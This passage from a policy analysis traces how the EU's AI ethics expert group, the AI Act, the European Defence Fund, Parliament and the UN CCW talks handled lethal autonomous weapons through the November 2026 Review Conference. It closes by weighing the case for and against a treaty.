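If netzpolitik.org is right, two academics got a passage removed by threatening to leave, which complicates the picture of industry against ethicists. Smuha writes that opinions on the most controversial points often did not divide by stakeholder group. Her examples are AGI and the "principle of beneficence", a duty to do good, so her remark does not show how members divided over red lines. A person's view of AGI does not determine their view of LAWS either, because a drone can choose its own targets without general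 intelligence, and someone who thinks AGI is science fiction can still want to ban such drones.

### Who objected to the passage on weapons

Metzinger and Pachl were present, and their accounts agree. But both had lost the argument, and Bonefeld-Dahl has not given her side. Netzpolitik.org does not quote Bergmann, whose account would be valuable because he worked for a company and had helped draw up the list.

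Neither Metzinger nor Pachl says in the article that industry members objected to the passage on weapons specifically. They describe pressure against the term "red lines", which also covered facial recognition and covert AI. Those uses probably mattered to far more of the group's companies than weapons did. Industry may have opposed the term because of them, and weapons may have lost their red-line status along with everything else on the list. Airbus, which makes military aircraft, had an obvious interest in the subject, but neither critic accuses it of anything. The group also deleted the claim that LAWS can reduce collateral damage, which an arms company would have had good reason to keep.

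The European Humanist Federation's *Stakeholders' Consultation on Draft AI Ethics Guidelines*, a response to the December draft, calls the lack of consensus on autonomous weapons "very concerning". The federation had not taken part in the group's discussions, but its intuition was that economic and strategic interests lay behind many of the disagreements.

Metzinger gave the most specific evidence two years later, in an interview with Forschung & Lehre, *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021). He recalled that weapons had been a major point of dispute. Many members wanted restrictions, and some of them argued that Europe should stay out of a military AI arms race. Others preferred to leave the matter to national governments. He did not identify them or say whether they came from industry. Their position was well grounded in the EU's division of powers. It would also have suited arms manufacturers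 in France, whose government opposed a ban.

The June recommendations used the term "red lines" again, which would be hard to explain if industry had a fixed veto on it. According to netzpolitik.org, Bonefeld-Dahl and Pachl were jointly responsible for drafting that document. Perhaps Digitaleurope had objected to Metzinger's list and not to red lines as such, or perhaps it saw little harm in asking for a dialogue about red lines that others would have to draw.

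In the 2021 interview, Metzinger blamed the arms lobby for the exclusion of autonomous weapons from the EU's proposed AI law. The Commission, not the expert group, wrote that proposal. He offered the explanation as his own opinion and named no company.

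## What the EU and the UN did about autonomous weapons after 2019

After 2019 the EU barred its defence fund from paying for some autonomous weapons but exempted military AI from its main AI law. The UN talks were still going in November 2026, when states extended them by two years to work on an instrument that may or may not be binding. The expert group visibly influenced the EU's civilian AI rules but had little influence on weapons policy, where most EU action originated with Parliament or national governments.

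### The White Paper and the AI Act

The Commission published its plans for AI legislation in a White Paper in February 2020, eight months after the group's recommendations. The White Paper took up the group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI but left out military uses. Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology who had also been in the group, criticised the omission of LAWS in an article for Tagesspiegel Background.

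They were partly right. The Commission had limited powers over defence, so it could hardly have proposed a ban on weapons in a single-market law. But the White Paper was a consultation document, and the Commission could have used it to start the debate about a moratorium that the group had recommended.

The EU's 2024 AI Act does not apply to AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, whether an army or a private company operates them (Article 2(3)). The Commission's 2021 proposal exempted only military purposes, and negotiators later added defence and national security. The Act's preamble gives two reasons for the exemption: national security is a matter for the member states, and public international law is a better framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The second reason is less convincing because states have not agreed on international rules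 for such weapons.

The preamble also refers to the group's 2019 guidelines. The Act bans some forms of social scoring and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. The group had listed both subjects as critical concerns, alongside LAWS. The limits on the EU's powers are enough to explain why the Act treats weapons differently, although they do not rule out the lobbying that Metzinger suspected.

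In 2020, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) proposed that the EU draw on the group's civilian guidelines to develop principles for the responsible military use of AI. Some of the group's requirements carry over easily, since armies also want software that is robust and that a commander can oversee. Transparency is harder, because an army will not explain to its enemy how a drone chooses targets. The principles would govern how armies use AI but leave open whether they may have a particular weapon.

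### What the European Defence Fund will not pay for

The EU restricted autonomous weapons by law through the European Defence Fund. Under Article 10(6) of its 2021 regulation, the fund may not support the development of lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions" in strikes against humans. The fund may still pay for early warning systems and for countermeasures with a defensive purpose.

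Parliament deserves most of the credit for this clause. It had said in its 2018 resolution that it would keep the fund's money out of such weapons, and negotiators reached a provisional deal on the fund in February 2019, two months before the group published its final guidelines. The clause also uses the standard of meaningful human control, which the group dropped from its passage on weapons that April.

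The word "possibility" in the clause means a weapon can qualify if an operator is able to control it, even if the army that buys it usually lets it run by itself. The clause covers only strikes against humans, so it seems to leave out weapons for destroying vehicles or radar stations, although people are often inside them.

Take a munition that circles over an area, compares what its camera sees with stored images, and dives onto the first match. The AI Act does not apply to it as long as its use is exclusively military. If a police force took over the search software to look for suspects, the Act would apply to that use. The fund's rule and the ban that Parliament sought in 2018 give different answers depending on what the munition attacks:

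| What the munition does | European Defence Fund | Parliament's proposed ban |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks soldiers, and no operator can intervene | Not eligible | Prohibited |
| Attacks soldiers, but has a mode in which an operator approves each target | Probably eligible | Depends on whether the operator has real control in use |
| Attacks unstaffed radar stations, and no operator can intervene | Probably eligible | Prohibited |
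| Shoots down incoming drones | Eligible as a countermeasure | Exempt |

Parliament's definition and the fund's rule differ most on munitions that attack radar stations, because the definition covers individual targets of any kind while the rule covers only people. Such munitions may differ little technically from ones that attack soldiers. A developer who has built software to recognise radar stations could retrain much of it on images of soldiers, and could pay for that step from a national budget.

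### Parliament in 2021 and 2026

In January 2021 Parliament repeated its call for an EU strategy to prohibit LAWS, by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions. It insisted that a person exercising meaningful control must always make the decision to select a target and take lethal action. Far fewer members voted in favour than in 2018, when 566 did, but the 2021 resolution also dealt with AI in health care, justice and public administration, so the vote is a poor measure of how many members had changed their minds about weapons. Parliament presented the demand as a repetition of its own earlier position, so the group's influence is not needed to explain it.

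Five years later, Parliament's priorities were very different. Most of the 327 numbered paragraphs in its resolution *Drones and new systems of warfare* (2026) are about how Europe can build, buy and use more drones. Parliament adopted the resolution on 22 January by 483 votes to 68, with 76 abstentions.

In paragraph 180, the main passage on human control, Parliament calls on member states to ensure that international law and a "human-in-the-loop principle" strictly govern new weapons, including drones with autonomous capabilities, so that people keep meaningful control over lethal force. On a strict reading, this is more demanding than the 2018 text, because a human "in the loop" has to approve an attack before it happens, while meaningful control might also cover a supervisor who can only call one off. But Parliament does not ask for a treaty or a ban. Its long list of reference documents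 includes UN recommendations on LAWS but neither its own 2018 resolution nor anything by the expert group.

Other paragraphs are hard to reconcile with paragraph 180. Parliament says AI let drones "autonomously identify and engage military targets" in Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack on Russian air bases in 2025, and cites this as a reason to promote AI in the European drone industry. If the drones did both without a person's approval, they did what Parliament had wanted to prohibit in 2018. Parliament also wants operators to train in "autonomous targeting" and the European Defence Fund to finance research on "AI autonomy". Both requests could be consistent with human control if the software proposes a target and a soldier approves it, but Parliament did not add that condition.

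It also wanted funding for drones to depend "exclusively" on efficiency, security, resilience and operational performance. Ethics is not on that list, although the fund's regulation excludes certain autonomous weapons. That exclusion still applies because a resolution cannot override a regulation.

Parliament recommends "drone strike teams with autonomous decision cycles". This seems to mean teams of soldiers who can act without waiting for headquarters, rather than autonomous weapons, because the preceding paragraph praises Ukraine for giving control of drones to platoons.

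In 2018 Parliament wanted a prohibition to prevent an arms race, but by 2026 it was more worried about losing one. It wrote that Russia was making several million drones a year, more than the United States and Europe combined, and it wanted to "preserve the Union's technological edge". The EPP had failed to get this argument into the 2018 resolution. Parliament also warned that fully autonomous drones could bring swarm attacks and targeted assassinations, but it presented these mainly as threats that Europe must defend itself against. Parliament's own summary of the 2026 resolution covers supply chains, small companies and combat doctrine, but omits the paragraph on human control.

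### The UN talks from 2019 to September 2026

In November 2019 the CCW's members endorsed eleven guiding principles, the ten from the previous year and a new one on the interaction between people and machines. The next Review Conference, in 2021, failed to agree on negotiations.

Supporters of a treaty then also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023. Stop Killer Robots counted 156 states in favour of the 2025 resolution, and its *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the figure for October 2026. These numbers overstate support for a treaty. The 2025 UN draft only notes the Secretary-General's calls to negotiate a binding instrument, so a government could vote for it without wanting a treaty.

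In Geneva, the GGE received a new mandate in 2023 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which allowed states to work on the content of rules before deciding whether they would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a draft from session to session. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 42 countries declared in September 2025 that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the total was 76, 70 of them parties to the CCW.

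Automated Decision Research has links to the campaign for a treaty, and some of the 76 states count as supporters because they belong to the African Group, which made a joint statement. This is probably a weaker commitment than signing up individually. Still, 70 is a majority of the CCW's 128 parties, so the supporters could have started negotiations under majority voting.

The mandate ended with a session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The session produced an agreed text (Arab News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026), but Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the report "heavily watered-down" and blames those two countries. Løvold works for Lex International, an organisation that wants a treaty.

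### Where EU governments agreed and differed

By 2025 the EU had something close to the common position Parliament had asked for in 2018. In a working paper for the CCW, the European Union (2025) wrote that people must retain "context-appropriate human judgment and control" over LAWS and remain accountable for decisions on the use of force. It supported a "two-tier approach", under which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. It expected the CCW to deliver "concrete results by the end of 2026".

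The EU's position is carefully vague, since "context-appropriate" is a more flexible standard than "meaningful" and the EU did not say which weapons belong in the prohibited tier. The European Union's *EU Statement -- UN General Assembly 1st Committee* of October 2025 is tentative even about the principle, describing the two tiers as a path to the weapons' "possible prohibition and regulation". Neither document calls for a legally binding instrument or mentions the expert group. The group's June 2019 recommendation to restrict the weapons is the closest of its texts to the two-tier approach, but the resemblance does not establish that the group had any influence.

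Individual governments went further. Austria, Belgium and Ireland were among seven countries that proposed negotiations before the 2026 Review Conference. On 22 October, 50 states including France, Germany, Ireland and Italy called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), summarising a report in The Guardian. The plan was to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and present a draft protocol at the end of the year.

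This was a considerable change for France, which had explicitly rejected treaty negotiations in 2018. A 2026 report in the French National Assembly also urged a binding instrument. But France may want a much narrower prohibition than Austria does. In the Geneva talks, it has reserved the term "fully autonomous" for weapons that set their own goals or change their mission without human approval. The circling munition does neither, so France could support a ban and still keep the munition, subject to whatever rules the second tier contained.

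The countries closest to Russia have other priorities. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the treaty against anti-personnel mines. This shows that they will give up an existing prohibition if they believe their defence requires it, though it does not settle what they think about autonomous weapons. Parliament wrote in its 2026 resolution that the eastern flank needs offensive precision strikes to deter an invasion, whereas Mediterranean states may need other capabilities.

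### The Review Conference of November 2026

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations, asked delegates for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, while about 100 states supported them (The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline*, 2026).

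Løvold describes how the text changed. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which mark wording that is not agreed. On Friday, the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".

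At about two in the morning on Saturday, the text was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later, the text had "elaborate" in place of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

The result is a mandate to draw up an instrument by 2028. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, supports the main points of Løvold's account and describes the agreement as "softened". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. Her positive view has some basis, since the previous mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument and the new one is to produce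 the instrument itself. The instrument could still become a binding protocol, but any one of the 128 parties can prevent that, and Russia has just shown that it is willing to.

### The case for and against a treaty now

Opponents of a treaty draw their best practical argument from the war in Ukraine. Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can complete an attack alone is more likely to reach its target. A country that gave up this ability could lose soldiers and territory.

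However, much of this autonomy would be compatible with a ban. If a pilot chooses a vehicle and the software only steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, a person has selected the target. Ukraine itself joined the EU's working paper on retaining human judgment and control. A ban is harder to defend for drones that fly deep into jammed territory and have to search for targets there. Its supporters should admit that it would remove a real military advantage.

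Opponents also doubt that Russia would join a treaty or respect it. Supporters reply that a ban can influence countries that never sign it, by making the weapon disreputable and harder to sell. The mine treaty is evidence for both sides. Many countries outside it stopped using or exporting anti-personnel mines, but five EU members decided to leave once they considered a Russian attack a serious possibility. Countries facing such a threat would probably be less likely to leave a treaty that regulates most autonomous weapons and prohibits only a few than one that prohibits them all.

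Bot Mutiny reports that the United States largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls in line with existing humanitarian law. That law already protects civilians, but it does not specify how much a commander must know about a target before releasing a munition that selects its own targets, and governments disagree about the answer. The CCW's members have added specific rules to general ones before. In 1995 they prohibited blinding laser weapons, a precedent that the European Union cites in its working paper. The precedent is encouraging, but blinding lasers were easier to ban because armies had much less use for them than they have for autonomous drones.

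The main reason to act soon is that armies do not yet depend on these weapons. Activists say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts, but ABC News reports that they have not been widely deployed. Prohibitions usually become harder to agree on after governments have bought the weapons and trained soldiers to use them. Sceptics could reasonably object that detailed technical standards written now will fit future technology badly, but a rule that a person must choose the target does not depend much on how the software works.

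Some supporters have concluded that they should leave the CCW. Løvold argues that states serious about protecting people will have to pursue rules elsewhere, as governments did to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Russia could not veto such a treaty but would not be bound by it, and the United States and Israel would probably stay out too. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's disarmament ambassador, argued for compromise during the conference. In a Reuters story in The Straits Times, he said that leaving without a deal would be "terrible for the world".

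The choice is awkward for the EU because its member states have agreed that the CCW is the relevant forum. Austria or Ireland could join talks elsewhere as individual states. To speak for the EU there, they would need the consent of all 27 governments, including those that have just left the mine treaty.
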